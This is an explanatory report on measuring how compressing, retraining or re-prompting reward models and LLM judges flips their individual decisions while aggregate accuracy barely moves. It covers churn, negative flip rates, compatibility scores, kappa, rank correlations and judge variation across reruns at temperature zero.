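# Measuring how an intervention changes an evaluator's individual decisions when accuracy stays the same

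## Evaluators, their decisions and why accuracy can hide changes

In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) compressed a reward model, a program that scores the quality of AI-written answers. Its accuracy on a standard test went from 88.41% to 88.38%, but the answer with the higher score changed in 119 of the test's 2,985 comparisons, about 4%.

Developers of language models need to compare far more answers than people have time to read, so they leave most of the comparing to other models, called evaluators. An evaluator is usually either a reward model, which is trained on examples of preferences and gives each answer a numerical score, or a judge, which is a language model instructed to grade an answer or choose between answers. Developers often change their evaluators, and afterwards they usually check whether accuracy has held up. That check misses reversals when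 as many decisions change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Researchers studying this problem count the decisions that differ before and after a change, work out how many would have differed if the unchanged evaluator had simply been run again, and trace how the reversals affect whatever uses the decisions.

### Reward models

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. For each pair, a labeller reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer, and the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer are recorded. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to turn these records into a reward model. The developer copies a language model, replaces the last layer (the part that predicts the next word) with a layer that outputs a single number, and trains the result on the pairs. r(x, y) denotes the number the model gives to answer y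 on prompt x.

The records contain choices and no scores, so the training needs a rule that connects the two. The rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a labeller prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the model's weights to maximise the probability of the recorded choices, which means minimising the average of log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)) over all pairs.

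The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, called the margin. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would change no probability, so a reward of 4.2 is meaningful only when compared with the reward for another answer to the same prompt. The margin's sign is the decision, and its size shows how strongly the model prefers one answer. A slight shift in the scores can reverse the decision on a pair with a margin of 0.05, but not on a pair with a margin of 5.

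### Judges

A judge needs no preference data of its own. The developer writes a prompt containing the user's question, the answer or answers, and the criteria, and the language model replies with a verdict. In the pairwise format, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reproduces a typical prompt with three possible verdicts: A, B or a tie. Other prompts use a finer scale, such as five steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

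In the grading format, the judge reads and marks one answer at a time, and the comparison comes from subtracting one mark from the other. This produces many ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade answers from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about 20 different values. The two marks were equal in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When Landesberg showed GPT-5 both answers at once and asked which was better, it called a tie on 3.9% of the same pairs. Most of the ties in the grading format therefore came from the coarse marks, even though the model could tell the answers apart.

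A judge can return a win, a loss or a tie, while a reward model in practice returns only a win or a loss. This matters for counting reversals because a judge's verdict can move from a win to a tie, and the person counting has to decide whether that is a changed decision.

Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. The common remedy is to run every comparison twice with the order swapped and combine the two verdicts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) codes the five verdicts from −2 to 2, averages the scores from the two orders, and counts a positive average as a win, a negative one as a loss and zero as a tie. The average also gives a rough margin. A prompt at 0.5 is a near-tie, and a prompt at 2 is a clear win in both orders.

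### How accuracy is measured

Measuring accuracy requires pairs of answers where we already know which one is better. The evaluator scores both answers, and the pair counts as correct if the better one scores higher, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%.

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues built mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, is the most widely used collection of such pairs. It has 2,985 pairs in four parts.

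| Part | Pairs | What the evaluator should prefer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 358 | A thorough, correct reply over a weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | A reply that follows the instruction over one that looks good but misses it, often by answering a slightly different prompt |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal when the request is dangerous or offensive, and a real answer when a harmless request merely contains alarming words |
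| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics over a version with an error |

Lambert and colleagues chose pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug or a false statement. Earlier test sets used ordinary human preferences, and accuracy on them peaked at 60 to 70% because the human labellers disagreed with each other. When a label is doubtful, we can tell that a decision reversed, but not whether the reversal was a correction or a new error.

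The published RewardBench score averages over the parts of the benchmark, so it can differ from the percentage of all pairs judged correctly. The 88.41% and 88.38% in the opening example are percentages of all pairs, and they differ by one correct pair.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to the benchmark. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. For most prompts the evaluator must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original. The ties domain contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good evaluator rates every correct answer above every incorrect one, without strongly preferring one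 correct answer to another.

Arena-Hard, by contrast, has no answer key and uses a judge to rank language models. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two models. They grouped the prompts into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. They dropped the low-scoring prompts and topics, and took two prompts from each of 250 topics. To rank a model, a judge compares its 500 answers with those of a fixed baseline model on a five-point scale, judging each pair in both orders. A Bradley-Terry fit turns these 1,000 judgments per model into a ranking.

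Li and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between this ranking and the one from human votes, for about $20 per model. This correlation doesn't measure how often the judge is right on a given prompt, because a judge could be wrong on many prompts and still put the models in the right order. Version 2.0 of the benchmark has a hard split of 500 prompts, 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the baseline. Yorke's experiments use this split.

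### What the decisions are for

Leaderboards depend on the average more than any other use does. If a judge wrongly favours model A on thirty prompts and model B on thirty others, the ranking of A and B stays the same. Landesberg accepts that overall measures of agreement can suit this kind of benchmarking, and Yorke accepts the same for ranking two systems.

Developers now use judges in place of human labellers to produce preference pairs, and each verdict becomes a separate training example. Reversing a verdict swaps the chosen and rejected answers, so the next model learns to prefer the answer that the original verdict would have trained it to avoid.

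Best-of-n selection also depends on single decisions. The developer samples n answers to one prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Landesberg gives an example of four answers whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect evaluator picks the first. If an evaluator gives all four the same score, the developer has to pick at random, and the expected quality is about 0.74. Such an evaluator can still look good across a whole dataset if it separates prompts that models answer well from those they answer badly, but that doesn't help it choose the best answer to a given prompt.

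Developers first built reward models for language models to use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first fine-tunes a language model to follow instructions, then collects preference pairs and trains a reward model on them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Landesberg points out, without measuring any training runs, that the direction in which the policy changes on a prompt depends on the difference between the rewards of its answers to that prompt. RLHF therefore relies on individual comparisons, but it uses so many that scattered errors may partly cancel out, while errors in the same direction would not. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly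 on the chosen and rejected answers, with the preference labels as the only feedback.

The same judge may be good enough for one release check and useless for another. If a team only wants to know whether the new version of its chatbot wins at least half of its comparisons with the old one, it needs a reliable average. But to find out which prompts got worse, or which answers to send to a safety reviewer, it needs each verdict to be reliable.

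### What changes an evaluator

In this report, an intervention is any deliberate change to an evaluator. The most obvious is retraining, either on new preference data or from a newer language model. Another is compression, which stores the model's weights at lower precision, often 4 bits each, to reduce the computing resources needed for scoring. Evaluators are early candidates for compression because they score so many answers.

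A judge can be changed just by rewriting its instructions. Yorke used several versions with the same judge, which told it to put technical accuracy first, to give its verdict without any reasoning, or that the task was coding assistance. Landesberg made the same kind of change by moving from separate grades to pairwise verdicts. Developers also correct evaluators for known biases, such as favoring long answers or heavy formatting. They also replace one judge with another, as Yorke did with GPT-4.1, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash instead.

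Some of these changes are meant to alter decisions, such as correcting a length bias, which should reverse certain verdicts. Others, such as compressing a reward model to save money, are meant to keep the verdicts the same, so every reversal is a side effect.

### Net and gross change

The published figures for the compressed reward model are enough to work out the full count of decisions before and after.

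| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right before | 2,579 | 60 | 2,639 |
| Wrong before | 59 | 287 | 346 |
| Total | 2,638 | 347 | 2,985 |

There were 2,639 correct decisions before compression and 2,638 after. Sixty decisions went from right to wrong (negative flips), and 59 went from wrong to right (positive flips). The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between these two numbers, which is one decision. Churn, the share of all decisions that flipped, depends on their sum, which is 119. Shewale and colleagues call accuracy a net quantity and churn a gross one.

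Accuracy cannot change by more than the churn, so a large fall in accuracy means that many decisions flipped. But many decisions can also flip while accuracy stays the same. This reward model started with 346 wrong decisions. If compression had corrected all of them and made 346 correct decisions wrong, 23% of its decisions would have flipped with no change in accuracy. Fewer decisions can flip this way in a more accurate evaluator, because it has fewer errors to offset new ones.

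Near-perfect cancellation is not typical, though. This case is the most extreme of the 24 combinations of reward model and compression method that Shewale and colleagues tabulate. Accuracy fell at least slightly in all 24, and in most it fell by enough to be distinguishable from chance, so the usual accuracy check would often have shown a change but understated its extent.

Churn shows that the evaluator now in use makes some decisions differently from the one that was tested, but it doesn't measure harm. Half the flips in the example were corrections, and a flip between two answers of nearly equal quality does little harm in either direction.

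Individual changes can also cancel out when there are no labels and the average is a win rate. Yorke ran one judge twice over the Arena-Hard prompts, with identical instructions and answers, and 105 outcomes changed. Of these, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, and the overall score moved by about one point out of 100. These changes occurred without any intervention, so a count of changes after an intervention includes some that would have occurred anyway.

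## Ways to count changed decisions

Suppose a developer retrains an evaluator and runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 pairs of answers. The developer knows which answer in each pair is better, so each pair fits into one of four cells, depending on whether each version chose the better answer.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right before | 790 (R) | 60 (N) | 850 |
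| Wrong before | 70 (P) | 80 (W) | 150 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

The letters stand for shares of all 1,000 pairs: R for right both times, N for negative flips, P for positive flips and W for wrong both times. Accuracy was R + N before the retraining and is R + P after it. The pairs in R cancel when we subtract:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (R+P)-(R+N) = P-N = 7\%-6\% = 1\%$$

$$\text{churn} = P+N = 7\%+6\% = 13\%$$

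So accuracy rises from 85% to 86% while 130 decisions change. (Chance alone could easily give the positive flips a lead of ten, and some of the 130 might have flipped if the developer had simply run the old version twice.)

A reader can also use these equations to rebuild the whole table from three published numbers, the two accuracies and the churn, as long as each item has only two possible decisions. For example, if a paper reports that accuracy went from 85% to 86% with 13% churn, then N is (13% − 1%)/2 = 6% and P is 7%, and the two accuracies then give R and W.

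### How much churn two accuracies allow

In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues defined churn as the percentage of items on which two classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) make different decisions. In their example, one classifier has 90% accuracy and its successor has 91%. If the successor keeps every correct decision and fixes one error in ten, churn is 1%. If the two never make a mistake on the same item, churn is 10% + 9% = 19%.

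The same reasoning gives limits for any two versions. The minimum is the change in accuracy, which is 1% in the 1,000-pair example. For the maximum, note that two versions can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Churn therefore can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, which Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, prove for any number of categories. Here the maximum is 15% + 14% = 29%. The actual figure is lower because the versions share some errors:

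$$\text{churn} = \text{error before} + \text{error after} - 2W = 15\%+14\%-16\% = 13\%$$

A range of 1% to 29% is wide, so it helps to have a reference point inside it. If the errors of the two versions were unrelated, the expected churn would be

$$0.85 \times 0.14 + 0.15 \times 0.86 = 24.8\%$$

The example has about half of that. Unrelated errors would put only 21 pairs in the "wrong both times" cell, and it holds 80.

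Versions trained on similar data usually share errors. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Each classified 78.3% of the images correctly, and exactly one of the two was right on 10.4% of them. If their errors had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 34%.

### Separating the harmful flips

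Churn counts both corrections and new errors. Yan and colleagues were worried about the new errors, because better average performance does little to reassure someone whose photo software starts mislabelling old photos. Their negative flip rate is the number of new errors, or negative flips, divided by the total number of items, N. In the example, it is 6%.

This rate tends to be higher on harder datasets, where errors are more common. To compare datasets, Yan and colleagues divide it by the rate expected if the old and new errors were unrelated, which is the old accuracy times the new error rate. The result is the relative negative flip rate, which in the example is 6% / (85% × 14%), or about 50%. When Yan and colleagues trained the same kind of image classifier twice on each of two photo collections, the negative flip rates were 6.4% and 7.8%, but the relative rates were 30% and 32%. Most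 of the gap between the negative flip rates came from the second collection being harder.

Two other scores use smaller groups as the denominator. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, report both of them:

- Backward trust compatibility is the share of previously correct decisions that are still correct, R/(R + N). In the example it is 790/850, or 92.9%.
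- Backward error compatibility is the share of current errors that are not new, W/(W + N). In the example it is 80/140, or 57.1%.

Trust compatibility can fall while error compatibility rises. Träuble and colleagues replaced the predictions of a weak image classifier with those of 16 successors in turn. On one set of photos, trust compatibility averaged 91% and error compatibility 78%. On a harder set, the figures were 73% and 93%. The first classifier had been right on only about 8% of the harder photos, so it had also been wrong on almost all the photos that a successor got wrong.

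These scores can be misleading when reported without accuracy. For example, a second hypothetical update to the same evaluator makes the same 60 negative flips but only 20 positive ones.

| Measure | First update | Second update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy after | 86% | 81% |
| Churn | 13% | 8% |
| Negative flip rate | 6% | 6% |
| Relative negative flip rate | 50% | 37% |
| Backward trust compatibility | 92.9% | 92.9% |
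| Backward error compatibility | 57.1% | 68.4% |

The second update is clearly worse, since it introduces as many new errors as the first and fixes fewer old ones. But its churn and relative negative flip rate are lower, and its error compatibility is higher. Its new errors are a smaller share of its total errors because it leaves more old ones unfixed.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) uses another measure, correctness agreement, which is R, the share of items the evaluator gets right both times. It is 79% for both updates. This measure mixes stability with accuracy, so an evaluator with 60% accuracy would score 60% when compared with an exact copy of itself.

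It can also help to calculate separate flip rates for decisions that started out right and those that started out wrong. *Are You Sure?* (2023) does this for language models whose answers a user challenges. In the first update, 60 of the 850 right decisions (7%) and 70 of the 150 wrong ones (47%) flipped. The two counts are close only because far more decisions started out right.

Whether the first update is worth having depends on how much weight new errors get relative to corrections. Träuble and colleagues assign a penalty to each negative flip and a benefit to each positive one, and test penalty-to-benefit ratios of 2, 5 and 10. With 60 negative and 70 positive flips, the update is a net gain only if the ratio is below 1.17, so it is a net loss at all three ratios they test.

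### Counting without labels

Churn is the only measure in the table that needs no labels, because the developer just runs both versions on the same items and counts the disagreements. Cormier and colleagues describe teams doing this with a billion unlabelled examples, so that even a change affecting very few items yields enough disagreements to study.

Labels are still needed to tell whether the flips are good or bad, but only for the items that flipped. In a comparison of two answers, each flip is either a correction or a new error, so a labeller who checks the 130 flips in the first update learns that accuracy rose by exactly 1 point on these pairs, but not whether it rose from 85% or 65%. The negative flip rate also requires labels only for the flips, while the two compatibility scores require labels for the unchanged decisions as well.

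### More than two options, and ties

When there are only two answers, changing a wrong decision makes it right. With four answers, as in most of RewardBench 2, an evaluator can switch from one wrong answer to another, and researchers disagree about how to count such a change.

Suppose that each of the 1,000 items has four possible answers, and that after the update the evaluator picks a different wrong answer on 50 of the 80 items it gets wrong both times. If every disagreement counts, churn is now 18%. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, would report 13%, because they count only changes between right and wrong, which they call "flips". Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, extend the negative flip rate to every changed decision that ends up wrong. That includes the 60 items that went from right to wrong and the 50 that went from one wrong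 answer to another, for a total of 110 items, or 11%.

Dutta and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out changes from one wrong answer to another. Users may not care which wrong answer they get, and in free-form tasks two models rarely produce exactly the same wrong text, so nearly every shared error would count as a change. Even on multiple-choice questions, including these changes would have raised the number of flips in their experiments with compressed language models by 19% on one benchmark and 43% on another. Echterhoff and colleagues argue for including them because users learn to work around a model's familiar mistakes. Träuble and colleagues give them no penalty, for simplicity, but accept that such changes could disrupt other software that uses the predictions.

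Whether to count a switch from one wrong answer to another depends on how the evaluator's choice is used. The switch doesn't change the recorded result if a developer only records whether the evaluator picked the correct answer. But if the system sends the chosen answer to a user, the user gets a different answer, which may be much worse.

Ties complicate the count, because a verdict can move into or out of a tie without reversing. Suppose a judge changes 130 verdicts out of 1,000, and 90 of those changes involve a tie. Churn, the share of verdicts that change, is 13% if changes involving ties are included, but only 4% if just reversals are counted. Both numbers are worth reporting.

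A count of all changed verdicts can be much higher than a count of reversed preferences. In Landesberg's comparison of two judging formats, the share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, so at least 55.9% of the verdicts must have changed, even if no preference reversed.

Ties also affect how flips relate to accuracy. Some developers might give a tie half a point when one answer is known to be better. A right decision that becomes a tie then lowers the score by half a point, so P − N gives the correct change in accuracy only if this counts as half a negative flip.

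### Agreement beyond chance

The first update left 87% of decisions unchanged. That sounds like close agreement, but two evaluators that choose at random between two answers already agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to compare human raters, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed share of agreements, and p_e is the share we would expect if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If each version picks answer A on half of the pairs and answer B on the other half, p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.87 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.74.

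Now suppose that A always comes from a strong chatbot and B from a weak one, and that both versions prefer A on 900 of the 1,000 pairs. If 130 verdicts change as before, raw agreement is still 87%. But p_e is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa drops to 0.28.

The drop reflects a real difference. With 65 changes in each direction, only 35 of the original 100 verdicts for B stay the same. A developer who wants a list of prompts on which the weak chatbot wins would therefore get a mostly different list if they used the new version. But still only 13% of all preference labels change, and a kappa of 0.28 overstates the change for a developer who just wants to know how many labels would change.

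Kappa also equals 1 minus the ratio of observed churn to the churn expected by chance. That is 1 − 13/50 in the balanced case and 1 − 13/18 in the lopsided one.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, apply the same formula to whether each decision was right or wrong, and call the result error consistency. They used it to test whether image classifiers and people fail on the same pictures. For the first update, chance agreement on correctness is 0.85 × 0.86 + 0.15 × 0.14 = 0.752, which gives a kappa of 0.48. The same 1,000 pairs have a kappa of 0.74 for verdicts, so a published kappa is hard to interpret unless the paper states whether it measures agreement on verdicts or correctness.

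*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) uses the correctness version to compare programs that run the same language models. With settings meant to remove randomness, one program matched the reference perfectly, with a kappa of 1.0, while another had a kappa of 0.81.

Error consistency can't reach 1 when the two accuracies differ. Even with the minimum possible churn of 1%, the first update would score only 0.96. The measure also treats two different wrong answers as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that two models that are always wrong in different ways would have perfect error consistency.

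### Probabilities, grades and rankings

Every count so far depends on which side of a line a decision falls. Goel and colleagues give two examples of how that can mislead. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, their decisions disagree although their probabilities barely differ. If one gives 0.99 and 0.01, and the other gives 0.51 and 0.49, their decisions agree although their probabilities differ widely.

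To deal with this, Goel and colleagues propose replacing plain agreement with the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each sampled from its own probabilities. They then correct for chance, much as kappa does. But before that correction, the measure is 0.50 for their first example and 0.51 for the second, so it hardly separates the two.

A measure from Bhojanapalli and colleagues distinguishes these pairs better. In its simplest form, you divide each model's probabilities by its largest one, add up the absolute differences between the models, and halve the total. This gives 0.04 for the near-identical pair and 0.48 for the other. Bhojanapalli and colleagues wanted to check whether predictions changed between training runs only because near-ties flipped. They found that near-ties were not the only cause, because the probabilities themselves had changed substantially.

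Measures like these can supplement a count of flips but can't replace it. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) shows that the total difference between two sets of probabilities puts an upper limit on the flip rate, but that limit is several times higher than the flip rate that compression causes.

Echterhoff and colleagues count positive and negative flips without a fixed cutoff, which suits judges that give grades. They score each output against a trusted reference before and after the update, then count the items that got better and the items that got worse. A developer could apply this to a judge by checking whether each grade moved closer to a trusted grade or further from it. Because a tiny change counts as much as a large one, Echterhoff and colleagues also report the average size of the gains and of the losses.

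Other uses depend only on the order of the grades. A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from 1 for identical to −1 for exactly reversed. There are two common versions. Kendall's tau looks at every possible pair of items and, if there are no ties, equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs whose order reversed. If 13% of the pairs reverse, tau is 0.74. Spearman's coefficient uses the distance each item moved:

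$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the change in an item's rank and n is the number of items. Large moves count for more because the formula squares them.

Suppose an evaluator ranks five answers to one prompt, and after an update the first and second swap places. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings is 0.8, and Spearman's coefficient is 0.9. Both would be the same if the fourth and fifth had swapped instead, but only the swap at the top changes which answer best-of-n selection returns. With 64 answers, that swap would leave tau at 0.999.

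Rank correlations can miss changed decisions in two other ways. If the new version grades every answer 10 points lower, the order is unchanged and the correlation is 1, but a developer who keeps only answers graded above 80 will keep far fewer. A correlation over a whole dataset can also be high just because both versions give higher grades on easy prompts. To learn about choices between answers to the same prompt, the developer has to calculate the correlation separately for each prompt and then average the results.

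When only the top of the ranking matters, top-k turnover measures the share of the old top k items that are missing from the new top k. If two of the old top three are still there, turnover is one third. *TopoQuant* (2026), which compares the words that a language model ranks highest before and after compression, uses a related measure called the Jaccard index, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The same example gives 2/4, or 0.5. Neither measure detects a change of order within the top three.

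Turnover also depends on the fraction of answers selected. Two unrelated rankings of 100 answers would share about one answer in their top tens, a turnover of 90%, but about 25 in their top fifties, a turnover of 50%.

With k = 1, turnover is the share of prompts on which best-of-n returns a different response. Shewale and colleagues measured it for six combinations of reward model and compression method, with 64 candidate solutions to each maths problem. The chosen solution changed on 14.6% to 65.7% of problems, but the final answer changed on only 2.6% to 9.6%, because many different solutions reach the same answer. Which range matters depends on whether someone reads the full solution or only checks the final answer.

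### Choosing a measure

A compressed reward model is supposed to make the same decisions as the original, so churn is the most direct test, and the developer can measure it on real prompts without labels. Dutta and colleagues argue that, for compressed models generally, accuracy measures capability, but a drop-in replacement should be judged by its distance from the original. Wrong-to-wrong changes should be counted if other software depends on identical output, for example because it stores and reuses earlier results.

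A new judge that is meant to be better than the old one has to change some verdicts, so the developer needs to measure accuracy and the negative flip rate together instead of aiming for low churn. Backward trust compatibility is useful if people already rely on the old judge's correct verdicts. The relative negative flip rate or error consistency is better for comparing updates on datasets of different difficulty.

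If the verdicts will become preference labels, the developer should count reversals separately from moves into or out of ties, because only a reversal trains the next model in the opposite direction. For best-of-n selection, the developer should measure how often the top-ranked candidate changes (top-1 turnover), using the kind of candidates the system will choose from in practice. For a filter that keeps the best tenth of a dataset, the developer should measure how much of that tenth is replaced, and for a filter with a fixed cutoff, how often the decision to keep or discard an item changes (churn).

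Rank correlation is best suited to leaderboards, where the items are whole systems and their order is the result. But a leaderboard often has few entries, and the coefficient can be high even when several of them have changed places. With six systems, a Spearman coefficient of 0.89 means that two pairs of neighbours have swapped places, and one of those pairs may be the top two.

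## Variation when the same judge is run again

Rerun disagreement is the share of items whose verdict differs between two runs of an unchanged judge. If 25% of verdicts change after a developer rewrites the judge's instructions, but 21% would have changed in a rerun with the old instructions, the rewrite accounts for much less than the full 25%.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and a setting called temperature controls how it picks one. At temperature 1 it draws at random according to those probabilities, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token. A judge run at temperature 0 should therefore give the same verdict every time, as long as the developer also pins it by requesting a fixed version of the model, so that the provider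 can't swap in a newer one.

Some developers forget to set the judge's temperature. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined an open-source safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute that left it unset, so the provider applied its default of 1. Some borderline answers then passed in about half of 20 identical runs and failed in the rest. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the variation, but the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed between runs. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, no longer accept a temperature setting.

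*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much lowering the temperature reduces variation between runs. Two OpenAI models judged the same 29 pairs of answers many times. Between temperature 1 and temperature 0, the average share of runs that went against the majority verdict fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, lists three likely causes of the variation that remains. One is that computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Providers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Another possible cause is expert routing. Many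 large models contain sub-networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them, and the choice can depend on which other requests are in the batch. Finally, the provider may send the same request to different generations of hardware.

These causes are hypotheses. Ayyagari could only send requests and read the replies, so the experiments measured how often verdicts changed but not why. In a 2024 experiment cited by Yorke, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty ran open-weight judges on local machines at temperature 0 and found no variation, which gives some indirect support to the idea that the providers' systems cause the changes.

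A rounding difference can change a verdict only if two tokens are almost equally probable. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, saw judges change their votes at temperature 0 and argue that this may not be a flaw, because the judge may rate the two answers as about equally safe. If a judge writes out its reasoning first, a near-tie between two words early on can also change the verdict by sending the rest of the reasoning in a different direction.

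### How much four judges varied

Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0, all on one cloud platform. The judges assessed stored answers from ten language models on three benchmarks. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, they compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, making 5,000 and 8,050 comparisons per run, respectively. On MT-Bench, they graded answers one at a time from 1 to 10, so a verdict there means which of two models got the higher grade, or that they tied. For each item, Ayyagari calculated the share of the 45 possible pairs of runs whose verdicts differed. The table shows the averages.

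| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench (first questions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Incomplete | 14.71% |

An average disagreement of 5% could mean that every verdict is slightly unreliable or that a few are very unreliable. Ayyagari distinguishes these cases by expressing the average as the share of items on which the judge ever changed its verdict, multiplied by the average disagreement on those items. For Gemini on Arena-Hard, this gives 12.5% × 39.6% ≈ 4.9%. The judge gave the same verdict all ten times on seven out of eight items, and its verdicts were close to evenly split on many of the rest.

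The second factor was similar for every judge, at 34% to 40%. An item that splits nine runs to one has 20% disagreement and an item that splits five to five has 56%, so the typical wavering item fell between these. Almost all the difference between judges came from the first factor. Haiku wavered on only about 19 of its 5,000 Arena-Hard comparisons. More runs expose more wavering items, so both factors depend on the number of runs and are comparable only between experiments with the same number of runs.

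The rankings were much steadier than the verdicts. Every judge put the same model first in all ten runs, and no model went from beating the baseline overall to losing to it. Gemini's top three and top five always contained the same models, although two Llama models with nearly equal win rates swapped places on AlpacaEval in four of the ten runs. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs, as did Sonnet 4.6's top five. Even Haiku's top five often changed, because two models were nearly tied for fifth place and a few flips were enough to swap them.

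A perfectly consistent judge would still leave much of the ranking uncertain. Ayyagari simulated drawing other samples of prompts and found that six of the nine neighbouring pairs in Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking were too close to separate with 95% confidence. The number was still six when the simulation left out the judge's variation.

These rates apply only to these judges on these tasks. In a pilot with 80 prompts and two closely related Gemini models, Haiku changed about 2.9% of its verdicts, over 20 times its rate in the main experiment. Ayyagari also didn't stop the platform from reusing stored replies to repeated requests, and any reuse would make a judge look more consistent than it is. If the platform reused replies more for some judges than others, that could explain part of the gap between Haiku and the rest.

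### Comparing new instructions with a rerun

Yorke measured how often a judge's verdicts differed between reruns and how new instructions affected its verdicts on the same items. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared stored answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Yorke used eight sets of instructions. One was Arena-Hard's default, which asks for reasoning before the verdict. The other seven combined one or more of three changes, which were putting accuracy first, asking for only the verdict label, and describing the task as coding assistance.

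Yorke ran the default instructions three times and the other seven twice, all on one day with a pinned version at temperature 0. GPT-4.1 mini's overall scores in the three default runs were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. But on average, the result for 21.2% of prompts changed from one run to another, for example from a win to a tie or a loss.

To separate the effect of new instructions from this variation, Yorke takes the churn between the old and new versions and subtracts the average of their rerun disagreements. This report calls the result excess churn. With the label-only instructions, 41.6% of outcomes differed from the default. Rerun disagreement was 21.2% for the default and 5.6% for the label-only version, an average of 13.4%, so excess churn was 28.2 percentage points.

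| Change from the default | Change in score | Churn | Rerun disagreement of new version | Excess churn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding description | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Accuracy first, coding description | −0.35 | 28.2% | 19.3% | 7.9 |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
| Label only, coding description | −3.52 | 37.7% | 7.0% | 23.6 |
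| Accuracy first, label only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |
| All three | −3.71 | 44.3% | 3.4% | 32.0 |

The accuracy-first criteria produced the clearest hidden change. The score moved by half a point, less than it moved between identical runs, but the excess was 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.1). The coding description had a smaller effect, mostly on the mathematics prompts, for which it was false. On the coding prompts, the excess was 2.2 points and could have been due to chance.

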